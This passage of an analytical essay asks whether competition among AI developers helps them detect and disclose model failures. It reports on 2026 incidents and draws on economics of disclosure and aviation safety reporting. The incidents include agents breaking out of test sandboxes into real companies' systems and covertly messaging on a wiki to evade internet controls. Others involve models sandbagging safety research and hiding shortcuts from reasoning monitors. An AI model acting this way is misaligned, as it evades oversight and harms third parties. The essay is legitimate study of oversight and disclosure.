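The late-May sighting at OpenAI also weakens the case for a single developer. The earlier comparison assumed that news travels quickly inside a company. But one team saw the agents' messages, another dealt with the damage the agents caused five or six weeks later, and the second team's leaders didn't know what the first had seen. A company four times the size could easily have more trouble of this kind.

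Pooling the four developers' transcripts wouldn't have solved the sampling problem either. The pool would have contained more break-ins but also many more ordinary runs, so a random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have been about as likely to miss the break-ins. A sole developer would have had to read every transcript or know which tests to examine.

On balance, the summer's events slightly favour the plural industry. It lost at most two weeks in sharing the news, but gained a second group of people who had a reason to search and no more urgent work. One episode is not enough to calculate how much time they saved, especially since a single contractor was involved in nearly every case.

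### What Anthropic did with OpenAI's account

Disclosure can also help a developer that doesn't share a supplier. Besides checking for open connections, Anthropic looked for the failure OpenAI had reported, in which models break out of a sealed environment. It ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal tests and reported that no model had broken out of its test environments to reach outside systems. It did find several mistakes in how staff had set up the environments. Models had used these mistakes, but without breaking into any outside systems.

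Anthropic then used OpenAI's account to design new tests. Its researchers suspected that models learn to behave recklessly when their training rewards cheating. To test this, they trained a model on 80 of Anthropic's real training tasks in which cheating was possible, then put it in simulated situations based partly on the Hugging Face incident. The model tried to escape and attack other simulated systems. None of Anthropic's publicly available models behaved as badly in the same simulations. The researchers thanked OpenAI for publishing the details.

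In September, Anthropic added a simulation inspired by parts of the attack on Hugging Face, alongside recreations of its own incidents. In the recreation of Anthropic's most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The figures are hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing that they were in a simulation, which was true.

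A one-line warning would have been enough to start the search of old transcripts, but building the simulations required a description of what the agents had tried to do and what had tempted them to do it. How much one developer learns from another's failure therefore depends on how much detail the other publishes.

### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed another group of failures. During tests and internal work, Claude had exploited a simple flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said their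 effect was minimal.

Claude submitted one visa application through a US government website in May and another 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The August applications came after the first disclosures about Irregular, while Anthropic was already tightening its monitoring. A company watching for models that break into computers can therefore still miss other failures, such as a model submitting forms on a website.

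In this case, the government may have passed the warning to other developers. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the White House, which then directed AI companies to secure their systems. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google or Meta searched their own records for similar actions. A developer that searches and finds nothing has little reason to announce it, so the lack of an announcement is almost no evidence that they didn't search.

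Website owners can also search after a disclosure. Researchers' report that OpenAI's agents had been using a little-known German wiki to exchange messages prompted the Wikimedia Foundation to check Wikipedia and its other sites. It found activity by OpenAI's agents there too, and Willison notes that their edits appear to have begun on 12 May. As a possible victim, the foundation could search without access to OpenAI's models or records, and it could have done so just as well if OpenAI had been the only frontier developer.

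### Accidental training on written reasoning

Google reported a very different fault on 13 October, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In one training run, Google accidentally exposed this written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 percent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who monitored the model only by reading its reasoning would have thought it had improved.

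Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In spring 2026, it discovered that some of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic traced the problem to several errors in its training software. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system, adding technical safeguards against repeating the mistake.

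Google's report can't have prompted Anthropic's search, because Anthropic found its fault before Google published. Anthropic published its own account on 31 August, six weeks before Google's, but we can't tell from the dates alone whether it led Google to check. The two companies may have found the same kind of mistake independently, as the first premise predicts if several developers are all looking carefully.

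Disclosure ought to work well for this type of fault. A rival can't see it by testing the finished model through an API, because the evidence is in the training software. But once a developer hears of the mistake, it can inspect its own software for places where written reasoning affects the reward. That should be much easier than noticing the problem from the model's behaviour, which may look better than before.

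### Covert underperformance

On 4 November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without admitting it. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) compares the model's results on similar coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as research on making models more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16 percent in the capability tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

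Other researchers had begun looking for related failures months earlier. Lynch and colleagues' sabotage simulations and case study of mislabelling didn't depend on OpenAI's disclosure. But a scenario in which a model either destroys a file or leaves it alone is unlikely to reveal that a model is doing a poorer job than it could.

Other developers can learn from OpenAI's report which comparison to make, but making it takes a lot of work. If graded items succeed or fail independently, a developer needs about 490 of them under each description to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 16 percent at the usual significance level. The developer also has to make the two sets of tasks equally hard, because otherwise the tasks could cause a gap instead of the model's attitude to them.

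It is unclear whether Anthropic, Google or anyone else has run the comparison, and by early December they had had only a month to do so. Anthropic could search for unexpected internet traffic in a day because the traffic had left traces in transcripts it already held. A developer looking for covert underperformance may have no suitable records to search, and would first have to write hundreds of matched tasks and get its model to attempt them.

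## Whether competition leads developers to disclose or to hide

The fifth premise, that developers disclose the failures they find, is true only some of the time. OpenAI published its findings on covert underperformance even though outsiders would have struggled to detect the problem. Google knew for about seven weeks that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems, but confirmed it only after a newspaper asked. Competition could make disclosure more or less common.

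### The developer's calculation

Suppose a developer has found a dangerous failure in its own model and nobody outside knows. If it discloses the failure, it pays a cost D in lost customers, bad publicity and information that competitors can use. If it hides the failure, it pays nothing unless the failure comes out some other way. That happens with probability p and costs E, which is larger than D because the developer now looks dishonest as well as careless. A developer that cares only about these costs discloses when:

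p × E > D

The table shows three invented cases in which exposure costs 100.

| Developer | Cost of disclosing | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 5 | 4% | 4 | Hide |
| Competitive | 20 | 25% | 25 | Disclose |
| Competitive | 20 | 15% | 15 | Hide |

A dominant developer loses little by disclosing a failure because its customers have few alternatives, but hardly anyone else is in a position to expose the failure if it stays silent. Competition increases both the loss from disclosing, because customers can leave, and the risk of exposure, because rivals and their testers may find the failure too.

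Competition raises both what a developer loses by disclosing a failure and what it can expect to lose by hiding it, so the effect on disclosure depends on which rises more. The dominant developer would disclose if its chance of exposure were above 5 percent, and the competitive developer would disclose if its chance were above 20 percent. The competitive developer may also lose more if it is exposed, since customers who feel deceived can go elsewhere. If it would lose 150 instead of 100, its threshold falls to 13.3 percent, and a 15 percent chance of exposure is enough to make it disclose.

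The chance that a hidden failure is exposed depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person has an independent 2 percent chance of talking, a secret that 11 people share has a 20 percent chance of coming out, and one that 40 people share has a 55 percent chance. Contractors, victims and employees who leave for a rival add to the number. But a sole developer with four times the staff of a competing developer may have more people who know about any given failure.

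When a developer and its rivals share a failure, the developer's chance of exposure also depends on whether the rivals disclose what they find. Suppose three rivals have the same failure, each finds it at a rate of 0.1 a month, and a disclosure by any of them would lead outsiders to check everyone's models. If the rivals disclose, the developer faces an 83 percent chance of exposure within six months, so it does better to disclose first. If they hide the failure, the chance may stay at 15 percent, and all four companies are better off hiding it. Either disclosure or hiding could therefore become the norm among the same four companies.

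### When silence counts as bad news

Some economists argue that companies will disclose even if nobody could expose them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. If buyers know that a seller is withholding information, they assume the worst, so every seller except the worst gains by disclosing it.

Suppose five developers have found zero, one, two, three and four dangerous failures, and each can prove its number at no cost. If all five stay silent, customers assume each has the average, two. The developers with zero and one would look better if they published, so they do. Customers now know the silent developers have two, three or four failures, an average of three, so the developer with two publishes as well. The remaining two developers average 3.5, so the one with three publishes, and customers can work out that the last one has four. Economists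 call this unravelling.

The argument doesn't require competition, because customers could draw the same conclusion about a sole developer that said nothing, though they would have no other developer to switch to.

Unravelling stops early if disclosure does the developer enough harm. If publishing loses a developer as much goodwill as 0.75 of a failure would, the developer with three failures stays silent, because the goodwill it would gain by publishing is worth only 0.5 of a failure. Customers then can't tell the two worst developers apart.

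It also stops if customers don't know whether a developer has anything to reveal. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can hide bad news when silence might mean they have no news. An AI developer that says nothing may be hiding a failure, may have searched and found none, or may never have searched. Until late July 2026, Anthropic was silent about its containment failures because it didn't know about them.

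Good news also has to be provable. A developer with no known failures can't easily prove that, because the evidence is in records that only it can search. Finally, customers have to notice when a developer discloses nothing and care about what that might mean, which is least likely when a failure mainly hurts other people.

If customers punish developers for the failures they report but can't tell which developers have searched for failures, a developer can protect itself by searching less. Pressure to disclose could then mean that fewer failures are found.

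### Finding, disclosing and fixing

Competition may affect each stage differently, and most studies of other markets measure only one. Some of the best data are on fixing flaws, because software companies leave a public record of flaws and patches.

Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied how long vendors took to release patches for flaws that several vendors' products shared. Vendors patched faster when more of their competitors had the same flaw, and they also responded to vendors in other markets that shared it.

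Competition for customers can't easily explain the second effect. A more likely explanation is that any vendor's patch reveals the flaw to attackers, which puts every unpatched product at greater risk. If so, part of what looks like competitive pressure comes from disclosure, and any company whose product has the same flaw could cause it.

Evidence from web browsers is less favourable to competition. In *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, Jo (2017) examined 586 browser flaws that vendors discovered and patched between 2007 and 2016. Vendors fixed flaws faster when the market was more concentrated. But for a given number of firms, more dominant vendors released patches more slowly. Jo found the same pattern in a later version of the paper, which used data from 2009 to 2018.

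A mathematical model in the earlier version suggests why. Browsers are free, so vendors compete on quality, and in the model the only quality that matters is security. With n equal firms, each chooses a security level of:

s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

Here a is the revenue from each user, φ is the cost of providing security, and B is the share of users who never switch browsers. With two firms, each can gain a lot by attracting the other's users. With four, each firm's security level is 87 percent of the two-firm level, and with ten it is 60 percent. If half of all users never switch, every firm's security level is 29 percent lower than if all users might switch.

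The formula gives a monopolist a security level of zero, because its users can't leave and better security brings in no new ones. In the model, each firm provides more security when there are a few firms than when there are many, but far more when there are two than when there is only one. Each of four firms spends less on security than each of two, but the four together spend one and a half times as much as the two. Much of that spending may go to duplicated work.

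Both studies measure patching time from when a vendor discovers a flaw, so neither measures how hard vendors looked for flaws. A company can also fix a failure promptly without telling anyone about it.

The closest evidence on disclosure itself comes from health insurance. In a 2005 study, the economist Ginger Zhe Jin examined whether American health maintenance organisations, a type of insurer, voluntarily released information about their quality. Insurers used disclosure to set themselves apart from competitors, but they disclosed less often in highly competitive markets. If competition simply forced information into the open, disclosure would have been more common in those markets. An insurer's quality scores are very different from a break-in by an AI agent, though, and voluntarily releasing poor scores differs from admitting to an accident that somebody else may reveal.

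### Inspectors who compete for customers

Competition can also make inspectors less willing to report what they find. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State, most of them garages. A garage that fails a car risks losing the owner's service and repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

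Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, made garages more lenient, though by less each time. Competition increased leniency more at new garages than at established ones, probably because new garages had few regular customers and many went out of business. It had less effect on garages whose customers were unlikely to leave.

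Bennett and colleagues used a change in New York's tests to check whether more competitive areas just had cleaner cars. From 2004, New York tested cars from 1996 onwards through their onboard computers, while older cars still had a tailpipe test that mechanics could manipulate, for example by testing a cleaner car instead. Competition increased leniency much more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which is hard to explain by differences in the cars.

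AI developers often choose their outside evaluators and may pay them, much as a driver chooses and pays a garage. If many evaluators compete for a developer's business, some may win it by being less strict. Bennett and colleagues mention a closer parallel in bond ratings, where issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. When a third agency entered that market, ratings rose and became less accurate.

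An evaluator that does not compete on price can still depend on a developer for access. OpenAI set the terms of the review that METR and Redwood Research carried out after the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The three reviewers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups want to stay on good terms with a developer because they depend on it for access.

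The comparison with garages has limits. A driver wants to pass whether or not the car is clean, while a developer has reasons to want to know about a dangerous failure before release. Evaluators are therefore more likely to be lenient in what they publish than in what they tell the developer privately. The state also fixed the garages' prices, so leniency was one of the few ways they could attract customers.

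Evaluators should be more independent when there are several developers. An evaluator that offends one of four developers can still work with the other three. If there were only one developer, a critical report could end the evaluator's access to frontier models.

### Secrets that rivals share

In July 2021, the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had colluded to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned their exhaust. Larger diesel cars carry a tank of fluid that neutralises nitrogen oxides. A bigger tank holds enough fluid to clean more of the exhaust between annual services but takes up boot space, so the three companies agreed to keep the tanks small.

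*Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tanks held an average of 16 litres, about 13 litres less than the cars needed to comply with the rules. In road tests, diesel cars on the European market emitted three times the legal limit on average. The paper estimates that the cost to society was between €0.73 billion and €2.51 billion, after subtracting the benefits to manufacturers and buyers.

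Each company already had an incentive to break the rules on its own. By breaking them together, the three reduced the penalties they could expect by at least €150 million to €571 million. Alé-Chilet and colleagues give three reasons:

1. If regulators caught all three, each would share the blame. This removed between 16 and 81 percent of the damage to their reputations.
2. A company that complied would lose sales to one that cheated, and so would have reason to report it. Between 12 and 39 percent of a lone cheat's extra profit would have come from the other two companies, so including them removed that reason.
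3. One unusually small tank would have looked suspicious. Three similar tanks looked normal.

All three reasons could apply to a shared AI failure. A developer gains little by exposing a rival if its own model behaves the same way, and outsiders may treat the behaviour as normal because every model has it. A plural industry can therefore hide a failure more securely than a single developer could, if all its developers have something to lose.

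But such a secret lasts only if every member keeps it. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel to the Commission. A sole developer has no partner that could expose it, although its employees still could.

Developers don't appear to have agreed to stay silent about the AI incidents of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the four developers affected by the open internet connections at Irregular disclosed the problem separately over seven weeks. When Anthropic published, it also called for others to check their own tests, which it wouldn't have done under an agreement to stay silent.

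Shared blame may have made later disclosures easier, because once one company has admitted a fault, the next can describe it as an industry problem. A company may therefore find it safer to hide a shared failure until another company discloses it.

### Google's seven weeks of silence

Google was the last of the four to publicly disclose its model's intrusions. They took place in May, during one of Irregular's exercises, in which the invented company had the same name as a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini got into one protected system by guessing passwords and into two others by using credentials from a public repository.

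Google heard about the intrusions at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them on 18 September. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) repeats The Verge's report that Google didn't disclose them until the Wall Street Journal approached it.

Google called the intrusions a case of "mistaken identity" rather than "model misalignment", in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In a statement in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had mistaken the websites for part of the test and had stopped in all three cases. She added that Google had worked with Irregular on changes to its tests and had made sure that the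 three companies knew about the intrusions.

By the time the public found out about the hacks, Google had already done some of what a responsible developer should do and had reportedly told the US government. In *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May*, McKay (2026) found it hard to reconcile telling the government with the view that the matter didn't need public disclosure. Gemini behaved more mildly than Claude Opus 4.7, which reportedly kept attacking in one of Irregular's tests after recognising that its target was probably real. But McKay points out that nobody can fully verify a model's own account of why it acted, so it is uncertain whether Gemini stopped because it understood its mistake.

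Jack Cable, chief executive of the security company Corridor, told the Journal that Google seemed to be hiding behind the norms of vulnerability disclosure, "which is a very different problem". Even by those norms, Google was slower to disclose than it is with other companies' flaws. Project Zero's early announcements come within about a week of a report, so a similar notice would have appeared in early August.

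The delay probably didn't slow the other developers much, because Irregular had already warned them. It mattered more to outsiders, who for over six weeks had reason to think only three developers were affected.

Google probably didn't expect the intrusions to stay secret, because Irregular, three outside companies and reportedly the US government all knew about them. It may have expected exposure to do it little harm, since three competitors had already admitted similar incidents. Or it may never have considered the chance of exposure, and decided only that the intrusions weren't the kind of event it makes public.

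Competition may have helped make the case public. Sabin describes Google as one of the few developers that hadn't disclosed a breach of this kind. Google's silence stood out because its competitors had disclosed such breaches, much as in the unravelling argument. If a sole developer had used Irregular, journalists would have had no other companies to compare it with.

### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

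OpenAI stopped another failure quickly but took much longer to acknowledge it. From 24 May 2026, its agents posted on DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German site about programming. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. The agents were taking timed tests that required them to look things up online, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around the controls on their internet access.

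A human moderator noticed the posts in June and started deleting them, and the agents responded by making backup copies. On 21 June, visitors using addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki as a person would. The posts stopped the next day, apart from a brief flurry on 1 and 2 July. The researchers who reconstructed these events concluded that OpenAI staff had probably seen the wiki and shut the agents down.

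Those researchers published their report on 4 September, and Reuters covered it the same day. OpenAI acknowledged the episode a day later. If its staff did find the wiki on 21 June, they seem to have stopped most of the activity within a day, but nearly 11 weeks passed before outsiders told the public.

OpenAI hasn't said when it learned of the posts. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Reuters' sources said officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while executives dealt with the breach at Hugging Face. Four sources also said attempts to widen the investigation met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Officials may have found out later than the staff who visited the wiki, since OpenAI's teams had also failed to pass on what they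 knew before the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI said publicly that it had historically "treated misalignment largely as a research question" and normally reported such behaviour in research publications. It said it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, and disclosed it promptly, because the agents had compromised the security of both companies. The wiki posts had seemed to OpenAI like another example of behaviour it had already described. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI also said that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases and that it was "past time" to define one.

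Google saw no need to disclose its incidents publicly because it didn't consider them misalignment, while OpenAI delayed publishing its case because it considered it misalignment. When companies define the categories themselves, either classification can lead them to withhold or delay disclosure.

Critics rejected the explanation. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the report, said OpenAI should have reported the episode immediately, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said it had refused to answer. The lack of an industry standard would be a weaker explanation for refusing to answer a direct question. OpenAI did file a report about the wiki with the European Commission, as Nolan notes, but the Commission wouldn't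 say when it received the report.

Willison doubts that a deliberate cover-up would have made sense, because the evidence was on public websites. Exposure was therefore likely. But disclosure may also have been unusually damaging, because OpenAI would have been admitting to a second group of misbehaving agents while still explaining the first. A company already facing one scandal has more reason to delay revealing another, even if waiting makes the eventual exposure worse.

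An independent team, not a competitor, exposed the wiki. The team had started looking for AI agents on the internet because of the attack on Hugging Face, and it used Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to think of places where agents might post. Within hours of the report's publication, another independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had his own agent search for the same odd names and phrases and found more sites. Axios reports that volunteers soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though they couldn't link most of the new ones to any company. If the industry had only one developer, its agents would have left the same traces for these researchers to find.

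On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also published six reports on cases from the previous six months. The timing suggests that public criticism influenced the decision to disclose more than the risk of losing customers did.

Developers also disclose failures that outsiders had little chance of discovering. OpenAI reported on covert underperformance in November, and Anthropic described how it had accidentally trained on its models' written reasoning. A company that considered only the chance of exposure would have hidden both. Researchers' professional habits may partly explain these disclosures, as may the wish to be trusted by governments and future employees. We can't tell how often developers disclose such failures, because we don't know how many they hide.

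### Racing and the time left for searching

A developer can disclose only the failures it has found, and a race to release new models may leave less time to look for them. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

In the model, each team has a level of capability and gives up some speed to gain a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another.

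Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if s − Δ is no larger than (1 − e)s, so the safest level it can afford is:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

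With a lead of 0.2, a leader whose rivals see losing as being as bad as a disaster (e = 1) can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. If e is 0.5, it can maintain 0.4, and if e is 0.2 or less, it can be completely safe.

The leading team's advantage tends to shrink as more teams compete. If capabilities are spread evenly and at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). When e is 1, the average safety level is 0.33 with two teams, 0.2 with four and 0.09 with ten. A single team has no competitors and can choose complete safety.

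Later models are less consistent, and those by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and by Polborn differ on whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous. All of these models assume that safety work slows development, which isn't always true. A developer that discovers a serious failure late may have to rebuild its AI system, a delay that earlier testing would have prevented.

If safety depends partly on time spent searching for failures, a race to release directly reduces detection before release. A developer that finds a particular failure at a rate of 0.1 a month has a 45 percent chance of finding it in six months of testing. If competition cuts the testing to three months, the chance falls to 26 percent. Users may then find the failure sooner than the testers would have, since far more people use the model after release, but some of them may get hurt.

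In August 2026, the leading developers slowed down somewhat. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work after the summer's incidents, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic took measures such as delaying some releases or giving models to selected partners first, though neither stopped. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Models of AI races leave out this sort of public alarm, which can affect every developer at once and so reduce what each loses by waiting.

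Developers could make up for some of the lost time by disclosing failures before release. If four developers each spend three months testing models with the same failure, the chance that at least one finds it is 70 percent, but the others benefit only if a developer that finds it tells them in time.

Competition gives a developer that finds a dangerous failure reasons both to tell its rivals and to hide it. A warning saves rivals the work of searching for the failure, which may help them catch up. But a developer that has to postpone its release to fix a shared failure may want its rivals to know, because they will then be under pressure to postpone theirs too.

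## Voluntary sharing of incidents between rivals

When a developer warns its rivals about a failure, it bears the harm of disclosure and they get most of the benefit. Suppose four developers each find one failure a year that also affects the other three. A developer that tells the others loses 3 units through embarrassment and lost advantage, and saves each of them 2 units in searching and repairs. If all four share, each gains 6 from its rivals' warnings and loses 3 from its own, for a net gain of 3. But a developer that keeps quiet while the others share gains 6. If all four keep quiet for this reason, none of them gains anything.

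The four could agree to cut off anyone who withholds a failure, but they would struggle to tell who had withheld one.

Economists studied this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to form information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), where firms in the same industry exchange reports of computer break-ins.

### Why firms free-ride

Firms may withhold information even when sharing it costs them nothing directly, as Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) showed in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, two firms each decide how much to spend on security. A firm's total expected cost is:

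P(x, θy) × L + x

Here the firm spends x, and the other firm spends y and passes on a share θ of its security information. The probability of a break-in, P, falls as x or θy rises, and L is the loss from a break-in.

In the simplest version, information from the other firm is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending. If each firm would spend 10 without sharing, and each now shares half of what it learns, each can reach the same level of security by spending 6.7, because the other firm's information is worth another 3.3.

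| Arrangement | Firm A spends | Firm B spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share half | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Only B shares half | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Neither shares | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Both firms are equally secure in all three cases, but A spends least when it takes B's information and shares nothing in return. B must then do all its own security work, and A benefits from half of that larger effort. B has the same reason to withhold, and once B withholds, A gains nothing by sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without some added incentive the firms will share nothing, even though both would save money if forced to share.

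The model leaves out embarrassment and the fear of helping a competitor, which are probably bigger reasons why AI developers stay silent. Gordon and colleagues note that such worries make the problem worse.

Sharing can also make a firm less secure. In one example, a firm that receives information cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a break-in rises from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm still comes out ahead because it saves more than the added risk is expected to cost it. An AI developer that searched less for failures because it relied on rivals' warnings might also save money, but other people would bear part of the added risk.

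Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the losses its partner actually suffers, minus a fixed rebate equal to the losses expected under full sharing. A firm that withheld a useful warning would then pay for the resulting losses. The scheme needs somebody who can verify the losses and knows each firm's risks, and the ISACs had no such arrangement. In a 2002 survey that the paper cites, about 48 percent of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it told an ISAC.

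### What closer competition does

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found conditions in which close competitors share the most security information.

In their model, two firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Sharing can hurt the firm that does it, because the information may leak and frighten its customers. But it also makes the other firm's product more attractive, since customers know that firm is learning from its competitor's experience. The other firm can then raise its price, which lets the firm that shared charge more too.

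The more similar the two products are, the more the firms would lose in a price war and the more they gain from anything that softens price competition, so they share more. Larger firms also share more. Sharing by one firm encourages the other to share rather than free-ride. Both firms share more if one commits before the other decides than if they decide at the same time.

"Closer competition" here means more similar products, not more competitors. Gal-Or and Ghose note that the benefit of sharing grows as the number of firms falls. In their model, sharing is therefore more beneficial when there are only a few developers with similar products, which is roughly what frontier AI has now.

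The result depends on customers being more willing to buy when firms share. If sharing makes them less willing, the firms share nothing. The result also weakens if security costs rise with sales, because shared information then lowers the rival's cost per sale and lets it cut its prices. AI developers' security costs may rise this way, since monitoring agents takes computing power for every task.

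Even in the favourable case, firms share less than would be best for society, because each ignores some of the benefit to the other firm and to customers.

### How a pilot's mistake becomes a warning

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain. Investigators found that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same air traffic control instruction, started to descend and barely missed the same mountain. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that this airline quickly warned its own crews but not other airlines. The industry as a whole learned of the danger only after the crash.

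The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976 as a result. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for it and grants the immunity. NASA runs it because the system needed a neutral party that people in aviation respected, according to AVweb's *ASRS*.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report, online or by post.
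2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, with no identifying details, to whoever is able to fix the problem. Urgent hazards get an alert bulletin and others a notice, and NASA discusses some of them in a monthly call with the FAA.
3. Analysts combine reports of the same event and select some for detailed study. They may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened.
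4. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of reporting. It removes all other identifying details and destroys the original.
5. The anonymous record goes into a public database. About 7 percent of reports get this far, according to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners.

The FAA can still find that a reporter broke the rules, but it won't fine them or suspend their licence if the violation was unintentional and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also have sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years.

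### Whether the reports make flying safer

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or one alert for every 278 reports. NASA has no power to order fixes, but some alerts led to them. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. After another alert, about two aviation charts that gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the FAA arranged a correction.

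These cases show that reports get hazards fixed, but not how many accidents the fixes prevent. ASRS has covered the whole country since 1976, so researchers can't compare American pilots who have it with a similar group who don't. Flying has also become safer for other reasons, such as better aircraft and training.

We can't settle the question from the number of reports either. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, but the danger of flying surely didn't increase 22-fold. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the reports alone. The best evidence for ASRS is the individual repairs, along with the TWA crash, which a warning to other airlines might well have prevented.

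### What carries over to AI

The Aviation Safety Reporting System avoids much of the collective action problem because airlines don't decide whether to report. A pilot who makes a mistake can send in a report and get protection from penalties, even if the airline would prefer to keep quiet. Most of the benefit still goes to other crews, but the protection gives the pilot a reason to report.

Airlines also have less to hide from each other than most rivals do. Their crews use the same airports, charts and controllers, so a report about a badly marked taxiway helps every airline and reveals nothing about how any of them competes. Airlines presumably also fear that a crash at one airline will put people off flying with the others.

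Some of this applies to AI. The open internet connections at Irregular were a hazard in a shared facility, and a developer could have described them without revealing how it trains its models. The summer's incidents alarmed the public about the whole industry, so developers share a reputation to some extent. But a failure caused by a developer's own training method is harder to report, because a useful warning may have to describe the method.

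Employee reports to a neutral body could also help. The OpenAI staff who saw agents exchanging messages in late May 2026 could have made such a report, and the body might have alerted both OpenAI's leaders and other developers. But a sole developer's employees could use the same channel, so this isn't an advantage of a plural industry.

Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI than in aviation. NASA received 106,087 incident reports in 2023 from people across American aviation. If only four AI developers report, anyone has a one in four chance of guessing which one is responsible, and a description of the model or the test may identify the developer.

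Immunity from regulatory penalties would also be less useful to AI developers than it is to pilots. Pilots fear losing their licences, and the FAA can promise not to suspend them. AI developers have more to fear from customers, journalists and lawsuits than from regulators, and no regulator can promise how customers will react. Immunity would become more useful if the law required developers to report incidents and penalised them for what the reports revealed.

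### The Frontier Model Forum

AI's nearest equivalent to an ISAC is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

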